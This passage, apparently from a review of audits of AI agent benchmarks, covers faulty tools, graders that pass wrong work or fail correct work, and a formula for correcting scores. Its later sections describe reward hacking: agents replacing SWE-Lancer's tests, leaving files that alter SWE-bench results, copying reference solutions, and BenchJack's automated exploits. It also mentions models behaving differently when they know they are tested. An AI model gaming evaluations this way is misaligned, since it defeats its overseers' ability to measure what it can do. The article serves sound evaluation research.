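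Tau2-bench is a good test of this rule because it has missing checks of both kinds, and the rule gives the right answer for each. Its airline policy warns the agent that "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met", and tells it to make sure of the rules before cancelling. The telecom policy similarly warns that the tool for requesting a payment will not check whether the bill is overdue. An agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket after reading the first warning has made the kind of mistake the benchmark is meant to catch. But an agent that tries to refuel a suspended line may be relying on the tool to refuse, as the description says it will, and plenty of ordinary software is written to try an operation and deal with the error.

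"Exactly when" is too strong, because whether an undisclosed simplification does any harm depends on which tasks it affects. The missing end time in AgentDojo's car-rental tool is a defect, because the tool doesn't work as described. But no task in the travel set needs that tool, so the defect has probably never affected a score.

Telling the agent what the environment does with its order can also be insufficient. Suppose MedAgentBench's message said that the environment had received the order but would not save it. The agent would no longer have a false belief, but it still wouldn't find out that a real server would have refused the order. The message would also reveal that the hospital was simulated, and a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. A truthful acknowledgement such as "request received" would avoid revealing the simulation, but the agent still wouldn't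 find out about the refusal.

A message to the agent also would not help a hospital manager who reads that a model has an "action success rate" of 70% and assumes that it changed 70% of the records correctly. The authors accept this limit, and their rule covers only what the agent knows, not how readers understand a metric's name. But for someone using another party's benchmark, disclosure to readers is at least as important as disclosure to the agent. The MedAgentBench paper includes a disclosure for readers, but the benchmark gives the agent false information. The audit found neither kind of disclosure for Tau2-bench's refuelling tool.

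### Which published scores are affected

The last step of the audit checks which scores a defect could affect. For the refuelling tool, a script searched the grading code for every place that reads the field the tool should not have changed. The authors call a task *exposed* if its verdict depends on such a field. Of the 2,285 telecom tasks that tau2-bench can generate, 1,135 are exposed.

This figure is weak evidence that scores are wrong. The defect makes a score wrong only if the agent refuels a line that isn't active and the faulty result then changes the verdict. The 2,285 tasks are also the full generated set, of which Barres and colleagues used 114 in their own evaluation.

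The authors replayed ten reference solutions, five for the refuelling tool and five for the flight-cancellation tool, and none triggered either defect. A further check showed that all 1,120 telecom reference solutions that add data do so on an active line, and that the two remaining airline solutions that use the cancellation tool don't trigger its fault either. So the tools' faults do not affect an agent that solves the tasks as the builders intended.

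To test what would happen if an agent did encounter the fault, the authors altered those 1,120 telecom solutions to suspend the line just before the refuelling and restore it just afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 with the published tool and failed all 1,120 with a repaired tool that refuses to refuel a suspended line. This shows that the grader cannot detect the fault. It does not show how often agents encounter the fault, because the authors wrote these solutions for the test, and a sensible agent would have no reason to suspend a line for a moment.

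The flight-cancellation fault is even less likely to show up in a score. The airline grader compares the database at the end of the agent's run with the one the reference solution produces. The agent and the reference solution use the same cancellation tool, which fails to release the seats each time, so the databases still match. The fault therefore doesn't distort the score, but this kind of comparison can't detect it.

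There is thus no evidence that these defects made any published tau2-bench score wrong, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that any defect affected a specific published score. Much the same is true of AgentDojo's scores.

In MedAgentBench, by contrast, the false message occurs in every action task that requires an order. The original paper reports action success rates between 0% and 71.33% for twelve models. The best overall result, 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, also includes tasks that only look up information. These numbers are sound as the share of tasks in which the model sent the right request or gave the right answer, but they don't show that a model can place an order in a working record system, where the server may reject the request.

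Later papers that use the benchmark tend to omit this distinction. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, who included three of the original developers, raised the success rate to 91% with a better scaffold and to 98% with a memory of earlier mistakes. The paper's discussion of limitations covers ambiguous instructions and rigid answer formats, but not the fact that the orders are never carried out. *Cura 1T* (2026), which presents a healthcare model, describes the benchmark as a test of whether a model can "execute" record workflows. It reports that training and a repair to the harness raised the success rate from 84.7% to 97.3%. The description doesn't make clear whether Cura 1T's developers changed how the benchmark handles orders. If they didn't, none of the model's orders were carried out.

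*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot dangerous orders, uses the environment more carefully. It explains that the server acknowledges changes without saving them, so its judges are assessing proposed orders rather than completed ones. This explanation takes two sentences and makes the paper's claim fit its evidence.

### The maintainers' response

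Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed that the main faults were still in the current code, then reported their findings and suggested repairs to the teams behind MedAgentBench, tau2-bench and AgentDojo on 12 September 2026. Their paper includes no reply from any of the three teams. The researchers could not report the fault in MM-ToolSandbox because its developers don't accept outside reports.

Kameron Black and Jonathan Chen, who worked on MedAgentBench, also helped to build *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026), which lists MedAgentBench among the tests that may assess only the intent of an action. In PhysicianBench, each task has its own record server in a container. The agent's orders change the record, and the grader queries the server to check that they are there. The paper is the closest thing to a later view from MedAgentBench's developers, and it shows that a benchmark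 can practically carry out an agent's orders and check the record for them.

The best model in that study, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, whereas models have scored over 90% on MedAgentBench. This gap can't be attributed to the working server alone, because PhysicianBench's tasks are also much longer, with 27 tool calls on average.

### What the audit can miss

The 34 tools are not a random sample. The authors included MedAgentBench and tau2-bench because they already knew of defects there, so the count of seven defects in 34 tools can't be used to estimate how common such faults are in other benchmarks. The AgentDojo figure of 5 in 25 is a minimum and applies only to that benchmark.

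The authors found seven of the eight main findings by reading source code, and the eighth with a simple scan of the code for suspicious patterns. The checker then confirmed most of them by running the tools. It did not run for MedAgentBench, where the authors compared the description with the code by hand. Running a tool exposed a fault that nobody had already flagged in only one case, the AgentDojo calendar tool.

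To measure how much the checker misses, the authors put 51 faults into the real tools. The checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other 7 gave no usable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause that covered the fault, but none of the test calls exposed it. Some of those changes may not have affected the tool's behaviour, leaving nothing to detect. The checker caught all five phantom effects that it could score, but only one of seven disabled preconditions, the type of fault found in the refuelling tool.

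False alarms seem to be rarer, though the evidence is thin. When the checker raised an alarm on a tool with a planted fault, it was right all 25 times. But it also raised an alarm on two of five harmless cases designed to look like faults. In one of the two, the test call set a reservation's baggage count to its existing value, so nothing changed, and the checker reported that the tool had ignored the request.

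Many clauses were never properly tested. On tau2-bench, 96 of the 180 results were "untestable" because no test call brought the environment into the necessary state. For other clauses, the result depends on how one reads the description. Tau2-bench's tool for suspending a line requires a reason, which it logs but does not store with the line, and the authors leave open whether the description promises anything more.

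Seventeen of AgentDojo's 25 tools passed this checker, but that is weak evidence that they are sound, because the checker misses most planted faults.

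## Do the graders pass correct work and fail wrong work?

A grader can give the wrong verdict even when the environment matches its description and the tools do what they report. Coding benchmarks are useful for studying grading faults because several teams have audited the same graders by different methods. Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, OpenAI filtered it into SWE-bench Verified in 2024, the data company Scale built the harder SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, and the start-up Datacurve published DeepSWE in May 2026. Each later builder set out to fix faults in the earlier benchmarks, but auditors have since found grading faults in all four.

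### How a past code change becomes a task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench builds tasks from issues and pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An *issue* is a user's written description of a bug, and a *pull request* is a proposed change that usually contains both the repair and new tests for it. The agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair, then edits the code without seeing the tests. The harness runs the tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, which should show whether the agent solved the problem. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the repair, which should show whether the agent broke anything else. The agent has to pass all of them. The original repair serves as the reference solution, or *gold patch*.

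This is an easy way to get many realistic tasks with graders attached, but the programmers wrote the tests to confirm that the one change in front of them worked. They had no reason to allow for other fixes, since nobody was going to submit any, or to make sure that the issue mentioned everything the tests checked.

In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether he is missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, in exactly the words of the original repair. The developers settled on those words in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees. An agent that makes the setting work instead will fail the test.

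To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and picked the 500 in Verified from the roughly 540 that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

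The rating form had a question about whether the tests would reject correct solutions, but none about whether they would accept wrong ones. A developer who noticed that a wrong solution could pass had to report it in a free-text field for other problems. "Verified" therefore meant that three people had looked for unfairly strict tests, and it was much weaker evidence that the tests would catch wrong solutions.

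### OpenAI's second look at Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

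A narrow test accepts only one way of producing the result that the issue asks for. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, a user complains that its class diagrams leave out type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added them using a new function called get_annotation. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden test file imports the function at the top. If an agent corrects the diagrams using a function with any other name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the agent fails the task without having its diagrams checked.

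A wide test checks for results that the issue doesn't describe. SymPy, a library for algebra, has a function that solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding the numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, for example, 0 is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function doesn't return it. An agent can fix this bug and still fail, because the tests cover all three issues that the original pull request closed, and the task describes only one of them. According to its summary, the pull request also added support for composite moduli, which are values of p that aren't prime.

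OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks it audited, which comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That rate can't be extended to the 362 tasks it didn't audit, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass, and unfair tests make a task hard to pass. False rejections are probably much rarer among the 362, but false acceptances may not be. If a task's tests accept wrong solutions, o3 will appear to solve it reliably, so an audit that starts from a model's failures is likely to miss it.

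The post's summary also says that all of the 59.4% have tests that reject correct work. The breakdown supports a slightly lower figure of 54.3%, or 75 tasks, which is the combined share for narrow and wide tests.

If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but still reports scores on 484 of the tasks.

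### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale designed Pro with some of these problems in mind. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, its engineers searched the histories of 41 projects for changes that made a new test go from failing to passing. Human experts then rewrote the loose notes around each change into a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes adding a description of the interface the agent had to provide. In the pylint task, such a description could have told the agent to call its function get_annotation, which would make the test fair but also give away part of the design. People also checked the tests for relevance and erratic results. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, described all the tasks as "human-verified" and reported a best score of 23.3%, by GPT-5.

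OpenAI's recommendation rested mainly on contamination. Its February post says that Pro "is not perfect" but that models reproduced its solutions far less often than Verified's. The post reports no audit of Pro's tests. Other companies still relied on the recommendation. Cognition, which makes coding agents, says in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it chose Pro "following OpenAI's recommendation". Its staff read hundreds of transcripts by hand to make sure that their own runs had worked, which is good practice but doesn't ensure that the benchmark's tests are fair.

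OpenAI audited Pro's tests a few months later and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the 286 reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

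Unlike the February percentage, these percentages refer to the whole public set. But the filter did not flag 445 of the tasks, so they got no closer review, and the count leaves out any faults the filter missed. The count could also be too high. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and OpenAI does not report mixing in any unflagged ones, so nobody knows how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never their most common label for any task, so the 37 flagged tasks that they didn't count as broken were presumably disputed or minor cases.

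Some of Pro's tasks again had narrow tests, which OpenAI now called overly strict tests, or wide tests, which it now called underspecified prompts. Other tasks had tests that covered too little of the request, so an incomplete solution could pass, and others had misleading prompts. The description of one such task, from the OpenLibrary project, called for a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

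The only check of every task in both benchmarks came in November. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted a task as overspecified, which covers both narrow and wide tests, only if both models answered that some correct solution would fail. By this rule, 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of Pro's 731 (35%) are overspecified. Both counts are higher than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's also include other kinds of fault.

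Aggarwal and Hu tested their method on tasks that people had already classified. It flagged 97% of the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's three reviewers had all found unfair, 78% of a set of Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired because the tests were too narrow, and 4% of tasks from Verified that seemed sound. This accuracy is good, but most of these cases were clear, and the models probably do worse on borderline ones. They could not measure a false-alarm rate for Pro because they could not find a set of Pro tasks that they were confident were sound.

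Researchers have since collected 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that users had reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, and Scale published a second version in September 2026. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several such repairs. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro therefore now need to be reported with a version number and a date.

### How a model can pass 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

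OpenAI's July post also says that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% of tasks it calls "broken" were all impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than 70%, so some of them must be passable.

A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks and 482 sound ones, which raises that minimum to 105. If the model failed one in twenty of the sound tasks, it passed about 41% of the broken tasks by the first count and 52% by the engineers'.

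One reason is that some broken tasks are easier to pass than they should be. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was low test coverage, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Overly strict tests accept only one of several valid choices, but a model can still pass if it happens to make the same choice as the original programmer. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best submissions to Verified passed 31% of the overspecified tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Four of the tasks they had classified as sound turned out to require a detail that the description left open, such as an exact error message or the order of a list, and nearly all the best submissions had supplied it anyway.

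The 31% is an average over 30 submissions to a different benchmark, so it doesn't carry over directly, but it is at the low end of what a score of 80.3% on Pro requires. Lenient tests probably explain some of the rest. Leaked answers may too, since The Decoder reports that some models copied the solution from the project's history.

The high score therefore doesn't refute the audit. The score partly reflects how well a model guesses what an unknown programmer did several years ago. Some of that guessing is real skill, because good engineers follow a project's conventions, but nobody can deduce an arbitrary function name from a bug report.

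A low pass rate on overspecified tasks doesn't prove that the failed solutions were correct, since such tasks could also be harder. To test whether the solutions were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overspecified requirements, then regraded 2,186 that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, raising their scores by up to 12 percentage points.

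Loosening a test can also let wrong solutions through, so the study included a comparison on tasks that neither judge had flagged. The model left those tests alone when it was free to do so. When it was forced to loosen them, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the rejected solutions were correct, but some of the 61% are probably wrong solutions that the weaker tests let through.

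### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

With known error rates, simple arithmetic can correct a score. The formula is the one from the login example. With *c* for the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, and the Greek letters that statisticians use for the rates of false rejection (β) and false acceptance (α), it reads:

observed pass rate = *c*(1 − β) + (1 − *c*)α

Suppose that *c* = 0.80, β = 0.10 and α = 0.25. Out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 80, and the grader passes 72 of those. The grader also passes 5 of the 20 tasks the agent fails to solve, so the score is 77%. This is only three points below the true rate of 80%, although the grader got 13 verdicts wrong, because the 5 false acceptances offset most of the 8 false rejections. A score that looks about right is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

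Solving the formula for *c* gives the correction:

*c* = (observed pass rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

With the numbers above, this is (0.77 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 0.80. The correction only works if α and β add up to less than 1, meaning the grader does better than chance. It also magnifies errors in the observed score, because dividing by 0.65 turns an error of one point into an error of about one and a half points in *c*. An equally large error in α or β changes *c* by less here, but those rates are much harder to measure than the score. If α were 0.10, the same score of 77% would imply that the agent solves 84% of the tasks, and if α were 0.40, it would imply 74%.

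Datacurve's audit of Pro shows how hard it is to get usable values for α and β. Datacurve was launching DeepSWE as a rival to Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, and it drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. It ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and a language model judged whether each solution solved the problem. On Pro, the graders accepted wrong solutions "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. On DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

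The 8.5% and 24% figures must be shares of all runs, so they cannot be used as α and β in the formula. VentureBeat also reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which is about the sum of the two figures. If they were the error rates for wrong and correct solutions, the overall error rate would lie between them.

Converting the published figures to α and β requires the share of runs that passed. If 45% passed, subtracting the 8.5% that passed wrongly and adding the 24% that failed wrongly gives a true success rate of 60.5%. Then β, the share of correct runs that failed, is 24 / 60.5, or about 40%, and α, the share of incorrect runs that passed, is 8.5 / 39.5, or about 22%. Both are much higher than the published figures.

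Even these rates don't carry over to other models. A grader that fails 40% of correct solutions would give a perfect agent at most 60%, yet one model scored 80.3% on the same public tasks. The grader can't have rejected more than about 20% of that model's correct solutions. The model may have been better at guessing the original programmers' choices, or it may have already known some of them. The language model that served as the audit's judge may also have been wrong. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) explains that the audit measured how often the grader and the judge disagreed, and either can be mistaken.

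So the formula is most useful for working out how far a score could be off under different assumptions. It can give a corrected score only if somebody has measured both error rates on the same model's solutions to the same tasks.

### Wrong solutions that pass

Datacurve built DeepSWE to avoid tests copied from pull requests. It has 113 tasks from 91 projects. Shi says that the task writers are often maintainers of the projects, and that they invent new work instead of taking it from the project's history. They also write the graders by hand, to check what the code does rather than how it is organised. The prompts are about half as long as Pro's, and the reference solutions are about five times as long. Epoch AI publishes DeepSWE scores, and in June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents.

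A grader that leaves the agent free to choose its own design should reject fewer correct solutions, but it may still accept wrong ones. Estimates of how often DeepSWE does this conflict. Datacurve's judge found wrongly accepted solutions in 0.3% of runs, while *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 43.5% of the solutions that had passed DeepSWE broke a requirement of the task.

Their system, TestJack, uses one AI agent to examine each passing solution and write new tests for requirements the solution seems to miss. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the agent's solution fails it. A second agent then checks the test against the task description, without relying on the reference solution, and discards it if it demands something the description doesn't ask for. This guards against the common audit mistake of calling a solution wrong because it differs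 from the reference.

Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions, or 34.4%. The share was 7.6% on Verified, 29.2% on Pro and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long engineering projects. The overall pass rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. This lower figure isn't a corrected score, because Yao and colleagues looked only at solutions that had passed, so any correct solutions that the graders had failed still count as failures.

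Different denominators explain little of the gap between 0.3% and 43.5%. Datacurve counted all runs and Yao and colleagues only passing ones, but even if just a third of the runs had passed, 0.3% of all runs would be about 1% of the passes. The two teams seem to have used different standards for "wrong". In one of TestJack's examples, the agent had to let a programming language assign values to part of a list in reverse order. Its solution works unless somebody assigns a list to a reversed version of itself, when the code overwrites values it hasn't copied yet. The task description covers this case, but the official tests don't check it. A judge could reasonably accept the solution because it basically does the job, while an auditor looking for any broken requirement would have to reject it.

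The stricter standard also makes long tasks look worse. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of missing each requirement, it will miss at least one in about 10% of tasks with 5 requirements and 45% of tasks with 30. Some of the difference between Verified and DeepSWE may come from this effect rather than from worse graders. The strict standard suits a buyer who wants code that is ready to merge, but when ranking models, a missed corner case in a 600-line change perhaps shouldn't count the same as a solution that doesn't work at all.

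Estimates for Verified differ too. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the official tests didn't cover, and tests to catch plausible but wrong solutions that the official tests accepted. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the passing solutions from the 30 best agents, compared with 7.6% for TestJack. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

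Yao and colleagues argue that extra tests of this kind may include incidental details of the reference solution. If so, some of the 19.78% are new false rejections. The two studies examined different agents, so the comparison is rough, but the objection is fair because a stricter grader is better only if the solutions it newly rejects are wrong.

Stronger tests lowered the score of Verified's top agent by 16.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise each leading submission's score by 6.6 to 12 points. These findings are compatible because they concern different solutions. If both corrections were right and applied to the top agent, its score would fall from 78.8% to between 69% and 74%. Citing only one of the two studies would therefore misstate the size of the error, and perhaps its direction.

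### Testing a grader with damaged solutions

All these audits need solutions from real agents. A builder can also test a grader before any agent has tried the task, by giving it solutions already known to be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this while evaluating Veritas, their system for writing graders for tasks that have none. They wanted to compare its graders with the official graders of existing benchmarks, so they first had to find out which official graders they could trust.

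In the basic procedure, the grader must pass the reference solution and fail an untouched environment. The researchers then damage the reference solution slightly, for instance by leaving out a step or changing a value, and expect the grader to fail it. Where possible, they also make a harmless change, such as adding a request that only reads data, and expect the grader to pass it. Zhang and colleagues applied versions of this procedure to several benchmarks.

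| Benchmark | What the researchers gave the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | The reference solution without one block of its changes | Full marks on 36 of 106 tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Solutions written to exploit a suspected fault in the grader's code | Wrong verdicts on 27 of 82 tasks |
| MCP-Atlas | The same answer twice, and a correct paraphrase of the reference answer | A different verdict the second time on 72 of 500 tasks; 47 paraphrases rejected |
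| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The finished result of the reference solution with some damage, or the result of a shortened version | Wrong results accepted on 6 of 66 tasks |

These counts are accurate only if each damaged solution was really wrong, and in Terminal-Bench many were not. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged results. The researchers reviewed these and found that 34 met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10, which came from 6 tasks, were wrong. Without that review, the researchers would have reported 44 false acceptances instead of 10.

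The 6 tasks are 9% of all 66 but 18% of the 33 that the researchers could test. The researchers excluded the other 33 because the reference solution failed, gave no verdict or could not run in their own set-up.

Zhang and colleagues describe no such review for DeepSWE. They call a reference solution with a block missing "incomplete by construction", but the reference may contain things that the task never asked for. They ran into this problem when they removed single lines instead of blocks. The shortened solutions got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the missing line was a comment or documentation, so they left that count out of their results. A whole block is more likely to matter, but it too can consist of documentation or tidying up. The 36 tasks are therefore only possible false acceptances, and someone would have to read the missing blocks to confirm them. Given TestJack's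 findings, many of them are probably real.

The evidence on Agents' Last Exam is better. An AI agent read the graders' code and reported 723 suspected faults, and a second agent, told to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The researchers were able to write and run solutions that tested 70 of these. In 31 cases the reference solution did not get full marks, so the test was inconclusive. Of the rest, 36 confirmed the fault, 2 refuted it and 1 failed to run. The published examples are hard to dispute. One grader gives full marks for a customer database in which every transaction belongs to an "unknown customer", because it compares only five totals. Another passes an analysis of survival times even when random numbers have replaced the times.

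MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use external tools, uses a language model to grade answers. The 72 changed verdicts are the firmest result in the table, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. If the grader both passes and fails an identical answer, it was wrong at least once. The 47 rejected paraphrases are harder to interpret, because a grader that is inconsistent on 14% of its tasks will reject some by chance, and this one also failed to give full credit to the reference answer's own words on 25 tasks.

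Zhang and colleagues conclude that official graders err mainly by being too lenient, whereas OpenAI found that graders in the SWE-bench family were mostly too strict. Much of this difference comes from which solutions were tested. Damaged solutions can reveal only false acceptances. Finding a false rejection requires a correct solution that differs from the reference, which is harder to produce because someone has to solve the task again in another way. Zhang and colleagues tested no such solutions on DeepSWE, so their result can't show whether its graders are too strict.

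Rejecting damaged solutions doesn't prove that a grader is strict enough either. The same researchers removed one line from the reference solution on 131 tasks in Verified, and the official tests caught the damage every time, excluding two tasks whose verdicts changed from run to run. Yet Yao et al. and Yu et al. each found wrong solutions by real agents that had passed Verified's tests. This is probably because the tests and the reference solution came from the same pull request, so the tests check the lines that the original programmer wrote. An agent that solves the problem differently can make mistakes that the programmer had no reason to test for.

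## Can a model score without doing the task?

In some tests, an agent can get the score without attempting the task, because the builder left another route to it open. In the login example, an agent could do this if it had permission to write to the results file. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score by a route the task's author did not intend. But some routes are so open that an agent can get the score by accident.

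### An agent that does nothing

The simplest check is to run an agent that takes no actions and returns empty answers. Its score should be close to zero. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

An agent that does nothing passes tasks that the builders deliberately made impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse to do. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never read the request scores as well as one that looked up the fare rules and declined. Leaving the ticket unchanged is the correct outcome, but it doesn't show that the agent knows the rules.

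These tasks still have some use. The GPT-4o agent would have scored at least 38% if it had left the database alone in all of them, so it must sometimes have made changes it should have refused. An impossible task is therefore informative only when the agent fails it. A builder could keep such tasks but report their results separately, or also require the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

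Real agents sometimes submit nothing too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, in which the agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The harness's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the grader gave it full marks, so the score was worthless even though nobody had cheated.

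### Two questions from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers task validity (whether success requires the ability being tested) and outcome validity (whether the grader detects success). τ-bench's impossible tasks lack task validity, because a model can succeed on them without the ability being tested.

An early version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack flawed web applications, gave agents credit for attacks they had not carried out as required. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the command had run, which inflated agents' success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The developers found another flaw because agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs. The agents could contact a server directly when they were supposed to make the application do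 it. Closing that path lowered the success rate by a further 10 points.

The checklist turns both questions into specific checks, such as clearing leftover data before each task. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, once left correct answers in memory that the agent's code could reach. Other checks are to keep the agent away from the reference answers and to look closely at tasks that agents pass or fail suspiciously often. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven.

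The worst result was on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the benchmark's tests. The builders had put the tests in a password-protected archive, but the password only stopped an agent from reading them.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark that follows the checklist. The agent under test can't reach the test data. A second agent computes the score with standard code rather than the tested agent's own, and a third reads every transcript for signs of gaming. The builders knew which shortcuts to close because they had first run agents on unprotected code and seen what the agents did.

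### Full marks with no task solved

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the PhD student Hao Wang, attacked eight well-known agent benchmarks with an agent designed to solve none of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer. The team blamed a general failure to isolate agents from the software that scores them.

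In May, the researchers gave a fuller account in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents BenchJack, a system that automates such attacks. A coding agent reads a benchmark's code, notes every point where the grader relies on something the agent under test can influence, and looks for eight classes of flaw. It then writes and runs an attack, which must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a real test.

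BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. One of the nine was OSWorld, where the April attack had scored only 73%. An attack's score is therefore a minimum for what a model could score without doing the task, since another attacker may find flaws that the first one missed.

A benchmark with few flaws can still be easy to exploit. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a model to score across the whole benchmark without doing the work. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in a container that includes the agent's changes, and the grader accepts the results from that container. The harness restores the original test files before the tests run but leaves other files the agent has added, and these can alter the reported results.

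Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs blocked almost all of the original attacks, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Those four had safer designs to begin with, such as stronger isolation. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still vulnerable, and none were in WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Patching the code can't separate an agent from a grader that shares its environment, so the builder has to redesign the test.

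"None" here means only that BenchJack found no more attacks. Anthropic's Claude Code powered both the attacker and the repairer, so a different attacker might still succeed.

The researchers made these repairs themselves, so anyone who downloads a benchmark from its maintainers may still get the flawed version. Few maintainers seem to have responded publicly. Terminal-Bench's team published a "leaderboard integrity update" in 2026, which *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) cites as evidence that agents had retrieved reference solutions. That problem is related, but the update doesn't appear to be a reply to the Berkeley team.

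BenchJack could read the grader's code, which a model being tested often can't. Its near-perfect scores therefore show that there is a way to score without doing the task, but not that an ordinary model would find it or use it.

### What AutoLab left open

Shao and colleagues distinguish whether a test *exposes* a shortcut, whether an agent *exploits* it, and whether the score *misleads* as a result. They applied this scheme to AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks, by examining each task's environment, its grader, and a transcript of an agent's attempt. They found exposed shortcuts in 24 of the tasks.

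| Where the shortcut lies | Tasks | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
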